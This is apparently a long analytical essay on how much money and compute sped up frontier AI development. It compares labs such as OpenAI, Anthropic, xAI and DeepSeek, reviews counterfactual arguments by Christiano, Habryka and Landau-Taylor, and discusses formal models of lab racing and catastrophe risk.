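Investors could also become less willing to pay. Epoch AI did not expect finance to limit compute growth in the near term, but it projected in June 2026 that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding.

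If spending stayed level, progress would slow but continue, because labs would still replace their chips with better ones and improve their methods. If hardware improved 1.4x a year and algorithms 3x, effective compute would grow 4.2x a year instead of 15x. Based on the shares in the table, the frontier would then rise by about 7 ECI points a year instead of 14, or by about 9 points if algorithms improved 6x a year.

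Those figures are probably too high for a long freeze, because algorithmic progress has so far depended on growing research effort. AI could eventually supply that effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate without more staff or compute if each extra ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is probably an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain would be only about 9% per point over the previous two years.

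However, the return per point seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A lab can now also use money to speed up research by running more copies of its own model as research labour.

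## Comparisons: labs with more and less money

Average returns on compute can't explain why labs with similar budgets get different results. If money mattered most, the labs with the most compute should lead and the poorer ones should stay behind. The table compares six labs. Its compute figures, in H100 equivalents, are the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and cover everything a lab uses for research, training and serving customers.

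| Lab | Main funders | Money raised | Compute, end of 2025 | Founding to near-frontier model | Latest standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Donors, then Microsoft, SoftBank and funds | $122 billion in March 2026 alone | 1.74 million | 4½ years (GPT-3, 2020) | Leading model scored 166 on the ECI, September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Google, since 2014 | None from outside since the sale | 1.58 million | Not comparable | Behind OpenAI and Anthropic in programming, May 2026 |
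| Anthropic | Tallinn and FTX, then Amazon, Google and funds | About $259 billion by November 2026 | 1.19 million | 2 years (Claude, 2023) | One of the two leaders, May 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | None from outside | 1.00 million | Not comparable | Spending heavily to catch up, May 2026 |
| xAI | Musk and funds, then SpaceX | At least $32 billion before the merger | 0.62 million | 2 years (Grok 3, 2025) | Falling behind Anthropic, by its own president's account, November 2026 |
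| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | More than $7.4 billion, all in 2026 | Not published | 1½ years (V3 and R1, 2024–25) | Not far behind the leaders, May 2026 |

Labs with more compute generally rank higher, though Anthropic ranks higher than its compute would suggest. The times from founding to a near-frontier model are evidence against money speeding up development, since DeepSeek was the quickest and had raised no outside money. Those times depend on which models count as near the frontier. For example, Anthropic's time becomes three years if its first qualifying model is Claude 3, from 2024.

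Newer labs also had an easier start. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $11 million two years later. A lab founded in 2023 could therefore reach the same capabilities faster than OpenAI had, even with no more money.

### xAI: a data centre in 122 days

Musk could draw on his other companies from the start. *Emails Show Elon Musk Diverted a $500 Million Shipment of Nvidia Chips* (Altchek, 2024) describes a December 2023 Nvidia memo, which recorded that Musk was redirecting 12,000 H100 chips ordered for Tesla to his social network X, and that Tesla would receive X's later orders in exchange. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on. X and xAI were then separate companies, but Musk owned both and could move scarce hardware between his businesses without waiting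 for a new order.

In 2024 xAI built Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, in 122 days, according to New York Times reporting cited in Takvim's *Elon Musk mühendislere patladı*. It saved time by powering the site with mobile gas turbines and Tesla batteries, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic turns to Elon Musk-owned SpaceX for AI compute*. Colossus 1 eventually held more than 220,000 processors and drew 300 megawatts. Developers usually need about two years to build a gigawatt site, so xAI built quickly even allowing for Colossus 1's smaller size. Investors funded the expansion through rounds of $6 billion in May 2024, $6 billion that December and $20 billion in January 2026.

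This effort briefly put xAI in front. In July 2025 its Grok 4 model scored 73 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks, while the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 70. Musk's funding clearly helped xAI, which could not have reached the top of this index within 28 months of its founding without a great deal of money. But OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 about a month later, so Grok 4 can have brought forward the best available capability by only weeks.

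xAI also wasted much of the compute it had bought. It planned to join Colossus 1 to two newer sites more than ten miles away and train on all three together, according to Bloomberg reporting in Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*. Data took too long to travel between the sites. Colossus 1 also mixed several generations of Nvidia chips, and in a joint training run the faster chips had to wait for the slower ones. The Information reported that Colossus achieved about 11% of its chips' theoretical maximum speed, against 40% at rival labs. If that held for everything xAI ran, its 615,000 H100 equivalents did only as much work as about 170,000 would have done at a rival.

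The 11% figure comes from a news report, and xAI has not published its own. The New York Times separately found that Colossus used less than half its capacity in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them*. The two figures measure different things, since a chip can be busy all day and still calculate slowly, but both suggest that xAI's problem was not a shortage of chips. xAI trained Grok 3 at Colossus 1, but had trouble when it tried to combine the site with others for larger runs. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* therefore overstates the problem when it claims that the site couldn't be used to train Grok.

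Customer demand for the spare capacity was also low. Downloads of the Grok app fell from more than 20 million in January 2026 to about 8.3 million in April, although a controversy over sexualised images had inflated the January figure. Daily users fell much less, from 13.9 million to 12.2 million.

SpaceX bought xAI that February in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026). In May it rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, one of xAI's competitors. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" earlier in the year, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*, but after a week of meetings with its senior staff he said he was impressed. SpaceX was about to go public, which gave it another good reason to want a large paying customer.

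SpaceX's AI division soon earned more from renting out computing than from Grok. It took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from rentals, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026). One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of the whole company's revenue, or about $5.0 billion, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. That is about half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter, and nearly a third of the $16.4 billion that SpaceX spent on AI equipment and buildings, some of which will be used to train Grok.

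In August Musk temporarily renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He told them that revenue per chip mattered more than benchmark scores, and that anyone who wasted chips would have to leave. In November the division's president, Mike Nicolls, told staff that they were falling behind Anthropic, and the company broke up the 60-person team behind its image and video generator. These accounts all come from one New York Times investigation, though SpaceX's published revenue supports the investigation's main point.

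SpaceX is still developing its own models. In May it was training Grok 5 at its second Memphis site, according to the prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026). Its computing capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.7 gigawatts in the year to September, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. Anthropic can give notice once fixed periods end in early 2027, and if it left, the chips would be free for Grok.

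Musk's money may therefore have advanced frontier AI more through Anthropic than through Grok. Colossus 1 held the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, a quarter of Anthropic's total at the end of 2025. Anthropic received this capacity within weeks, while it was rationing customers' usage. It said it would use the site mainly to serve customers, so any benefit to research was indirect, from other chips it could keep for experiments and from revenue it would otherwise have turned away.

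### DeepSeek: a hedge fund's laboratory

Liang's hedge fund had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips for its own research before American export restrictions began in 2022, so when DeepSeek started in 2023, it already had compute that most start-ups would have had to rent. In December 2024 DeepSeek published V3, a model nearly as good as the best American ones, and in the technical report it put the cost of training at $5.576 million. Many people took this widely quoted figure for the cost of building the model.

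DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying the 2.788 million hours of chip time used to train V3 by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The training run used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and lasted a little under two months. DeepSeek states that the figure leaves out earlier research and trial experiments. It is not what DeepSeek actually paid, because it also leaves out salaries and DeepSeek did not rent the chips.

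OpenAI's final training took about 10% of its research compute in 2024. If DeepSeek's share was the same, its whole effort would have used about $56 million of chip time. DeepSeek has not published its share, which may be higher because a lab with few chips may run fewer experiments. Even $56 million would be surprisingly little compared with the billions that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending.

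In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. OpenAI had shown the first version of o1 four months earlier. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. DeepSeek has stayed roughly that far behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI described open models like DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality". DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April, was the largest to date with open weights (trained parameters that anyone can download), and it runs on Chinese chips from Huawei.

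Liang had long avoided outside money but changed his mind in 2026. The amount under discussion rose from at least $300 million in April to more than $7.4 billion by June, according to The Decoder, while the valuation rose from $10 billion to over $50 billion. Reuters could not independently verify the terms, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. DeepSeek plans to spend the money on research and computing, according to Mint, and some of its investors want it to charge for more of its products. Liang evidently expects the next models to cost much more, since a lab that could keep up cheaply would have little need for $7.4 billion.

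The round was still about a ninth the size of Anthropic's in May. DeepSeek may not have been able to use much more money, because American restrictions keep the best chips out of China. An analyst quoted in Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* argued that labs unable to buy those chips have no reason to match American computing budgets. DeepSeek's lag behind the leading labs is therefore weak evidence about the effect of money, since a much richer DeepSeek would have faced the same restrictions.

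### Anthropic with less than OpenAI

Anthropic is the best evidence against a simple link between compute and rank. By Epoch AI's median estimates, it had about 68% as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 gigawatts and OpenAI's at 1.9. The gap in cloud spending was wider. Anthropic's bill for 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year.

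Yet Anthropic was often level with OpenAI or ahead. In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could finish half of the tasks that take a skilled person about 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest time METR had published, though the margin of error ran from under two hours to over 20. An OpenAI model took first place in early February 2026, and a newer Claude took it back later that month. On the ECI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was ahead in September 2026. The two labs have kept overtaking each other, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's much larger budget.

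Part of the answer is that OpenAI uses a larger share of its compute to serve customers. It has around a billion users, and in 2025 it split its compute about evenly between serving them and research, which left about 870,000 of its 1.74 million H100 equivalents for research. Anthropic spent an estimated $4.1 billion of its $7.3 billion compute bill on research that year, or 56%. The same share of its hardware would be about 670,000 H100 equivalents. By this rough estimate, Anthropic had 77% as much research compute as OpenAI, a smaller gap than in total compute.

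A lab with 77% of another's research compute is less than half a doubling behind. Since a doubling seems to equal two and a half to four months of progress, the shortfall would put Anthropic one to one and a half months behind if the labs were otherwise equal. A good choice of research direction could easily outweigh that. Anthropic also concentrated on programming, where businesses pay well, and its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The comparison shows that a lab with somewhat less money can lead, but it is little evidence about labs with a tenth as much, none of which has led the frontier in these years.

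### Google and Meta, which needed no investor

Google has long had plenty of money without winning the AI race, but it is unclear whether its lab, DeepMind, had more compute than OpenAI. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to about five million H100s, and paid for most of it with advertising revenue. But it rents about half of its AI capacity to cloud customers or uses it to serve them, and other products such as recommendation systems use part of the rest. DeepMind's share could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

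Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in programming but still a serious contender. DeepMind's owner, Google, can also gain from Anthropic's success because it owns a large stake in Anthropic and rents it chips, so it has less reason than an independent lab to give every chip to its own researchers. Google is also short of chips despite owning many. It agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing starting in October 2026, according to a filing described in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*.

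Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, but in mid-2025 it used about half of that compute to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Late that year Mark Zuckerberg moved resources towards frontier models. He also offered leading researchers very high pay. Meta was still trying to catch up in May 2026. This could mean that extra money helps little, or only that six months is too short a time to produce a model with new staff and chips.

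### Billions before a first product

Since 2024 investors have given some new labs more money before their first product than OpenAI had in its first four years.

Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. It raised $1 billion that September from venture funds including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation, though it had no product. Alphabet and Nvidia were among its backers. The company had announced that it would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so outsiders can't judge its progress from its lack of releases.

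Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025 in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz. Three months later it released Tinker, a service for adapting existing open models, and it has published research on training methods. This work is useful, but it did not produce a new frontier model. AMI Labs, started by Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, raised about $1 billion in March 2026, with Jeff Bezos's investment firm among the lead investors. LeCun thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence and wants to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves, so language benchmarks may never be a fair test of his lab.

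Bezos has put more of his effort into Project Prometheus, which he runs with the scientist Vik Bajaj. It started in November 2025 with $6.2 billion, 50 times as much as Anthropic's first round, and aims to build AI that helps engineers design things such as rocket engines and medicines. It later closed a $12 billion round at a valuation of $41 billion, according to The Decoder's *Jeff Bezos' AI startup Prometheus closes $12 billion round*. Before that round closed, the Financial Times described it as an expansion of the first $6.2 billion, according to Newsbeast's *Τζεφ Μπέζος*. The total may therefore be $12 billion or $18.2 billion, depending on whether the later figure includes the earlier one.

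Bezos joined JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and BlackRock in the $12 billion round, according to StartupCafe's *Jeff Bezos atrage încă 12 miliarde dolari pentru startup-ul AI Prometheus*. None of these reports gives the size of his personal contribution. Prometheus had shown no products by then, and Bezos called it premature to share details. He said much of the money would go to compute, especially to generate data. He and Bajaj were also raising tens of billions of dollars for a separate company that would buy stakes in engineering and design firms and use their data to train Prometheus's models.

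The newest labs are too young to count as failures. xAI and Anthropic each took about two years to come near the frontier, and in November 2026 Prometheus was one year old and AMI Labs was younger. So far, the newest labs are better evidence of what investors will fund than of what that funding can produce.

### Why the comparison proves little

Six labs are too few for statistical analysis, and they differ in other ways besides money, including their founding dates and the chips they may legally buy. The list also leaves out most labs that raised large sums and then fell behind. Inflection AI, which Mustafa Suleyman and Reid Hoffman helped found in 2022, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from Microsoft, Nvidia, Bill Gates and others. In March 2024 it claimed to have nearly matched GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Within weeks Microsoft had hired Suleyman and most of the staff, and Inflection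 stopped competing at the frontier. A list of well-funded labs made in 2023 would have included Inflection, and money would look less decisive.

Talent is an even larger problem, because investors look for it before they pay. They gave Sutskever's company $3 billion because he had helped to build OpenAI. If the company produces an excellent model, his ability may explain both the model and the money. Anyone who compared his lab with a poorer one led by unknown researchers would then overstate the effect of money by crediting it with some of what his ability achieved.

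Comparing labs with equally good staff wouldn't solve this, because labs also use money to hire staff. Prometheus hired people from OpenAI, DeepMind and Nvidia, among them Kyle Kosic, an xAI co-founder who had led the building of Colossus. If funding lets a lab hire better people and they build a better model, the improvement is partly an effect of the funding. A comparison that holds talent fixed would leave out that part and understate the effect of funding.

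Rich owners also spend most when they are behind, as Meta did in 2025, so large budgets appear alongside mediocre models even if the spending helps.

Labs also learn from one another. DeepSeek could follow OpenAI's reasoning model within four months partly because OpenAI had shown the approach worked, and DeepSeek then published its own method for anyone to use. Kosic had worked at OpenAI before xAI, so he took experience to two rivals in turn. When a poorer lab benefits from a richer one's spending, the gap between them shrinks, and comparing them understates what the money achieved. OpenAI's budget may have sped up both labs, but the table credits DeepSeek's progress to Liang.

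A better test would be a lab that gained or lost money for reasons unrelated to its research. FTX's collapse was nearly such a case, but Anthropic had already received the money. Musk's decision in 2017 to stop his gifts to OpenAI comes closer, because he was fighting over control of the lab and had just praised its results. OpenAI missed its fundraising target in 2018 but still published the first GPT model that June. Nobody knows what it would have built that year if it had also had Musk's $20 million.

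## Arguments and models: what would have happened without the money

Nobody can test what would have happened without the first funders of DeepMind and OpenAI, so arguments about their effect depend on assumptions about what everyone else would have done. Some of the people most troubled by the question belong to the circle that supplied the money. On LessWrong, a web forum where many people who fear AI write, Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace suggested that their movement had "a quite large counterfactual effect" on when advanced AI would arrive, through its part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They would have preferred a world without the three labs, though they were unsure. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quoted the passage and agreed that the influence was remarkable, but took a more favorable view of it.

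### Could anyone else have paid?

The early money looks hardest to replace at DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015. A backer needed a fortune, a belief that general AI was possible and the patience to wait years for a product. Few people had all three, and many of those who did knew one another. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, notes that Thiel was already a donor to Yudkowsky's research institute when he met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Founders who failed to persuade these backers had no other group to approach. The early funding also made the later investments possible, since Google bought a lab with a working program and Microsoft invested in a team that donors had assembled.

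But the founders could have done AI research without a lab of their own. Google paid $44 million for Hinton and two students in 2012. One of those students, Sutskever, was working at Google when OpenAI recruited him. Without OpenAI's donors, he would probably have stayed there and had far more chips to work with. Funding was therefore scarce for independent labs that aimed at general AI, but much less scarce for the researchers they hired. The evidence of scarcity also comes largely from founders' recollections, and they may have had more support in their early years than they remember.

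### Would Google have got there anyway?

One argument is that OpenAI's funders determined which company released the first famous chatbot but hardly changed when it came out. Google had nearly everything it needed to build it first. Its researchers had invented the transformer, and Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Google had more than 150 times as many graphics processors as OpenAI. Chips were improving for everyone, and any lab could read the published research.

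Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021, leans this way. His *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defends his work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give answers they rate highly. He argues that others would have done the same work before long and that simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. In the comments, he told Habryka that he generally gave more weight to fundamentals and less to chance than Habryka did.

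Yet Christiano's own list of what had shaped AI investment includes Google's early decision not to scale up language models aggressively. A company with the chips and the method can leave them unused for years, especially if it earns a great deal from another business. Habryka added that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only lab besides OpenAI to set up its own RLHF process, and its staff came largely from OpenAI. If the method was bound to appear, several separate groups should have been close to developing it.

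In early 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine that behaved much worse than ChatGPT. Participants in the discussion believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took this as evidence that RLHF had made the difference between a sellable product and an unsellable one. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as much. The commenters were guessing at how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, so the example can't settle the question.

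### Did careful funders displace careless ones?

Tallinn said he invested in Anthropic to displace money from investors who didn't care about safety. This is the best defence available to a funder who fears AI, because if his money only replaced theirs, he could own part of a frontier lab without having sped it up.

The defence that someone else would have funded the labs fails to the extent that the early funders' money was hard to replace. People who credit those funders with making the labs possible can't also use this defence.

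The displacement argument also depends on the assumption that the lab would exist anyway. If concerned funders, colleagues and recruits together persuaded the founders to start Anthropic, they helped add a competitor, and replacing one shareholder with another does not undo that competitor's effect.

### Labs that provoked other labs

A new lab can speed up its rivals by frightening them. Metz and colleagues report that Musk's anger at losing DeepMind to Google helped prompt him to start OpenAI, and former OpenAI staff then founded Anthropic. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is widely credited with setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. If these causal links are all real, Thiel's £1.4 million investment in DeepMind contributed indirectly to the creation of most of today's frontier labs.

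Such chains have no natural end. Someone who credits Thiel with OpenAI must also credit whoever introduced him to Hassabis, and so counts the same acceleration at every link. Christiano made a similar objection to Habryka's claim that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He listed OpenAI's existence, decisions at Google, the transformer and several other causes, and said that if each had an effect of the size Habryka had in mind, together they would add up to far more than the total change in investment.

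Christiano then partly withdrew the objection. When causes are independent, their variances add up rather than the sizes of their effects. Suppose investment typically differs from expectations by $100 billion. A hundred independent causes that each moved investment up or down by $10 billion would fully account for this, because 100 × 10² = 100². One product could therefore move investment by $10 billion without reducing the credit due to other causes.

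The two men then estimated how much sooner the money might bring AGI. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2–5% of it. Christiano thought that a lasting increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and a single year's increase by less than a week. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go much more directly into AGI than most AI spending did, making each dollar perhaps three to five times as important. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more drastically.

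Another participant doubted that the largest companies could spend so much so quickly. To spend $50 billion each, four companies would each have to hire about 55,000 people, assuming $300,000 in salary and $600,000 in equipment per person. If total investment was closer to $100 billion, Habryka's $10 billion would be 10% of it, and Christiano's method would give a delay of several weeks rather than one or two.

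Christiano much later added a footnote in which he guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. Donors were funding OpenAI when he began this work, so their money contributed to some of that speedup.

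Even if Christiano's figures are right, they are little evidence of what the founding gifts did, because he was estimating the effect of one product and of one researcher's work, assuming OpenAI, Google and everyone else were still in place. He also conceded that the better argument against people like him was that they had helped train language models at all, rather than that they had worked on RLHF in particular.

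### Landau-Taylor's charge

Landau-Taylor argues that the whole movement of people who feared superintelligent AI did more than anyone else to speed up its development, because they spread the belief that it was possible and enormously powerful. In his account, ambitious people responded to the claim about its power. He compares the movement to environmentalists whose campaign against nuclear power led to more coal-burning power stations.

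Landau-Taylor also cites evidence other than funding. Musk and Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, and months later they helped found OpenAI. From 2015, effective altruist leaders invited the heads of AI labs to recruit at their conferences, and the movement kept supplying the labs with researchers until some of its leaders turned against the labs in 2022. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leading figures why their warnings would not inspire people to build the technology they were warning about. He says both already knew the argument and thought it might prove true.

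Recruitment may be the more serious part of the charge, since good researchers were harder to replace than money once large companies began to invest. But his history only shows who was involved, which doesn't establish what would have happened without them. He says little about Google's own research, which would have continued without any of these people. He also attributes Thiel's investment to the movement because Thiel had donated to Yudkowsky's institute, although Thiel may have been more excited than frightened by the institute's writing.

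Few readers who discussed the essay on LessWrong disputed the funding history. Most objected to Landau-Taylor's claim that a slower pace would achieve nothing. He assumes that supporters of a slower pace want time for governments to become wiser, and he thinks American institutions are getting worse. Several readers replied that they wanted time for technical research on alignment, which accumulates whether or not governments improve. Others said that he had treated many groups with different aims as a single movement, and that most policy organisations were working for transparency and safety research rather than a pause. These objections are about whether faster AI is harmful, and they mostly do not address his claim about what made it faster.

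*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* accepts that the labs sped up progress but argues that they also made safety part of the field. It imagines a history in which Yudkowsky never spoke to Hassabis or Altman, nobody outside science fiction took AGI seriously, and the public learned about language models in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's actual release. The essay warns against drawing conclusions from fiction, and the date is only a plausible guess. But the scenario removes all the early labs at once, so it addresses the question about founding money more directly than Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks.

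### A formula for the delay

The disagreements above concern three quantities, which a simple formula combines:

delay avoided = (1 − chance of replacement) × the lab's own delay × share of that delay passed to the frontier

The chance of replacement is the probability that another funder would have paid the same amount just as soon. The lab's own delay is how much later it would have reached its results if nobody had paid. The last term is the fraction of this delay that would have carried over to the best model from any lab.

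Someone who thinks other funders and labs were ready might choose a 70% chance of replacement, a delay of 12 months and a share of 0.3, which gives 0.3 × 12 × 0.3, or about one month. Someone who thinks the first funders and labs were nearly unique might choose 20%, 24 months and 0.8, which gives 0.8 × 24 × 0.8, or about 15 months. These inputs are illustrations, not estimates from data.

| Change from the cautious case | Chance of replacement | Lab's own delay | Share passed on | Delay avoided |
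|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 12 months | 0.3 | 1.1 months |
| Lab's own delay doubles | 70% | 24 months | 0.3 | 2.2 months |
| Replacement less likely | 20% | 12 months | 0.3 | 2.9 months |
| More of the delay passed on | 70% | 12 months | 0.8 | 2.9 months |
| All three | 20% | 24 months | 0.8 | 15.4 months |

The larger answer is about 14 times the smaller one. Replacement and the share passed on each account for a factor of 2.7, and the lab's own delay accounts for a factor of two. A lab's records are most informative about its own delay, the smallest of the three factors. They are much less informative about investors who never had to make an offer, or about what rivals would have done.

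A funder can also rate high on one input and low on another. Thiel's investment in DeepMind was probably hard to replace, but Google was bidding for researchers within two years, so much of any delay might never have reached the frontier. Assuming a 20% chance that someone else would have replaced his money, a 24-month delay if no one had, and a 0.3 share of that delay reaching the frontier, his money brought the frontier forward by about six months. In Anthropic's 2026 public offering, investors ordered nearly seven times the shares on sale, so any single buyer would almost certainly have been replaced, and the other inputs hardly matter.

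The formula can mislead in at least two ways. If a lab's success alarmed its rivals into spending more, those rivals would have moved more slowly without it, and the share passed on could exceed 1. A delay may also shrink with time. Christiano argues that if AI had attracted less money early on, people would have underestimated it for longer and then increased spending faster once they noticed, so most of the delay would have disappeared before AI became dangerous.

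Averaging each input separately also gives the wrong answer when the inputs move together. Suppose two histories are equally likely and the lab's own delay is 18 months in both. In the first, hardly anyone else cared about general AI, so (1 − chance of replacement) and the share passed on are both 0.8. In the second, many people did, and both are 0.3. The average delay is 6.6 months, but multiplying the average inputs gives 5.4 months.

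### Models of rivalry

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of how labs respond to one another. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The probability that its AI then causes a disaster is 1 minus the team's safety level.

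A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning but makes its victory more dangerous. The model looks for the point at which no team can gain by changing its safety level alone. When no team knows anyone's skill, even its own, the result is:

chance of disaster = 1 − μ / (e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n

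If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. More teams also increase the danger when everyone knows everyone's skill. If each team knows only its own skill, more teams can reduce the danger. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

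The model shows that a funder who creates an extra lab may make AI more dangerous even if the first powerful system arrives when it would have anyway. A funder who replaces another in an existing lab doesn't change the number of labs. The model contains no dates, so it can't show whether an extra lab speeds up AI development.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds the speed of development as a factor. The model covers a future "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on capability research. A lab that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what every lab has.

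The link from compute to speed is an assumption:

pace of progress = research productivity × √(research compute)

Quadrupling research compute therefore doubles the pace at any given level of capability, but shortens the takeoff by less than half. This is because each lab's compute doubles every six months in the model, and a faster lab reaches the later stages after less of that growth. With Gan's baseline of 18 months, four times the research compute throughout would shorten the takeoff to about 11 months, and half the baseline compute would lengthen it to 22.

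Labs race because each one counts only part of the danger it creates. A lab slows down by a month only if the month reduces danger by more than a certain threshold:

threshold = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a reward is worth for each month it is delayed. κ measures how strongly finishing early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the threshold is about 8.3%. If a rule set the same research share for every lab, the threshold would be only 0.25%, because the labs would take all the danger into account and none could gain on the others.

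| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 18 months and the 75% in the three-lab row are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their compute on research. The other rows follow from those choices.

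Taken at face value, the table implies that whoever funded the third lab shortened the takeoff by almost ten months. But this depends heavily on the table's assumption that total danger at a given research share stays the same however many labs there are, so that each of two labs is responsible for half of it and each of three for a third. Gan also considers three labs of which one almost stops research. The other two then cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and by the model's formula they finish in about 20 months. Losing one competitor therefore delays the finish by two months in this case and almost ten in the table, mainly because the two cases differ in how much of the danger each remaining lab counts as its own.

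Rivalry also matters less when the danger is smaller. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the competition for the prize closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule, or 39% if the labs already have to count all the danger from their own research. If the chance is 25%, the two figures are 69% and 20%. If real labs ignored the danger altogether, then in the model they would race at full speed however many there were.

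Copying also makes it harder to estimate how much a lab sped up AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a country that is six months behind a leader and learning from it. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, because it has less left to copy as the gap closes. Both figures are assumptions about countries, but the same mechanism would apply to labs. It suggests that if a lab had never existed, a rival would have reached that lab's level later than its current lag implies.

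### Evidence from other industries

Data on venture capital help show how risky private investment affects invention. Kortum and Lerner (2000), in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, compared patents in 20 American industries over three decades. Industries that received more venture capital produced more patents, but investors may have gone where the good ideas already were. To test whether the funding itself increased patenting, they used a 1979 policy change that let pension funds put more money into venture capital, which raised the supply of money for reasons unrelated to new ideas. Between 1983 and 1992, venture capital averaged less than 3% of what companies spent on research and development, but they estimated that it may have accounted for 8% of industrial innovation.

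Investors may help companies by monitoring them as well as by funding them. In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend (2016) studied new airline routes that made it quicker for investors to visit companies they had already invested in. Those companies then produced more patents and were more likely to be sold or listed on the stock market. Since the investors had chosen the companies before the routes opened, skill at choosing good companies can't explain the improvement.

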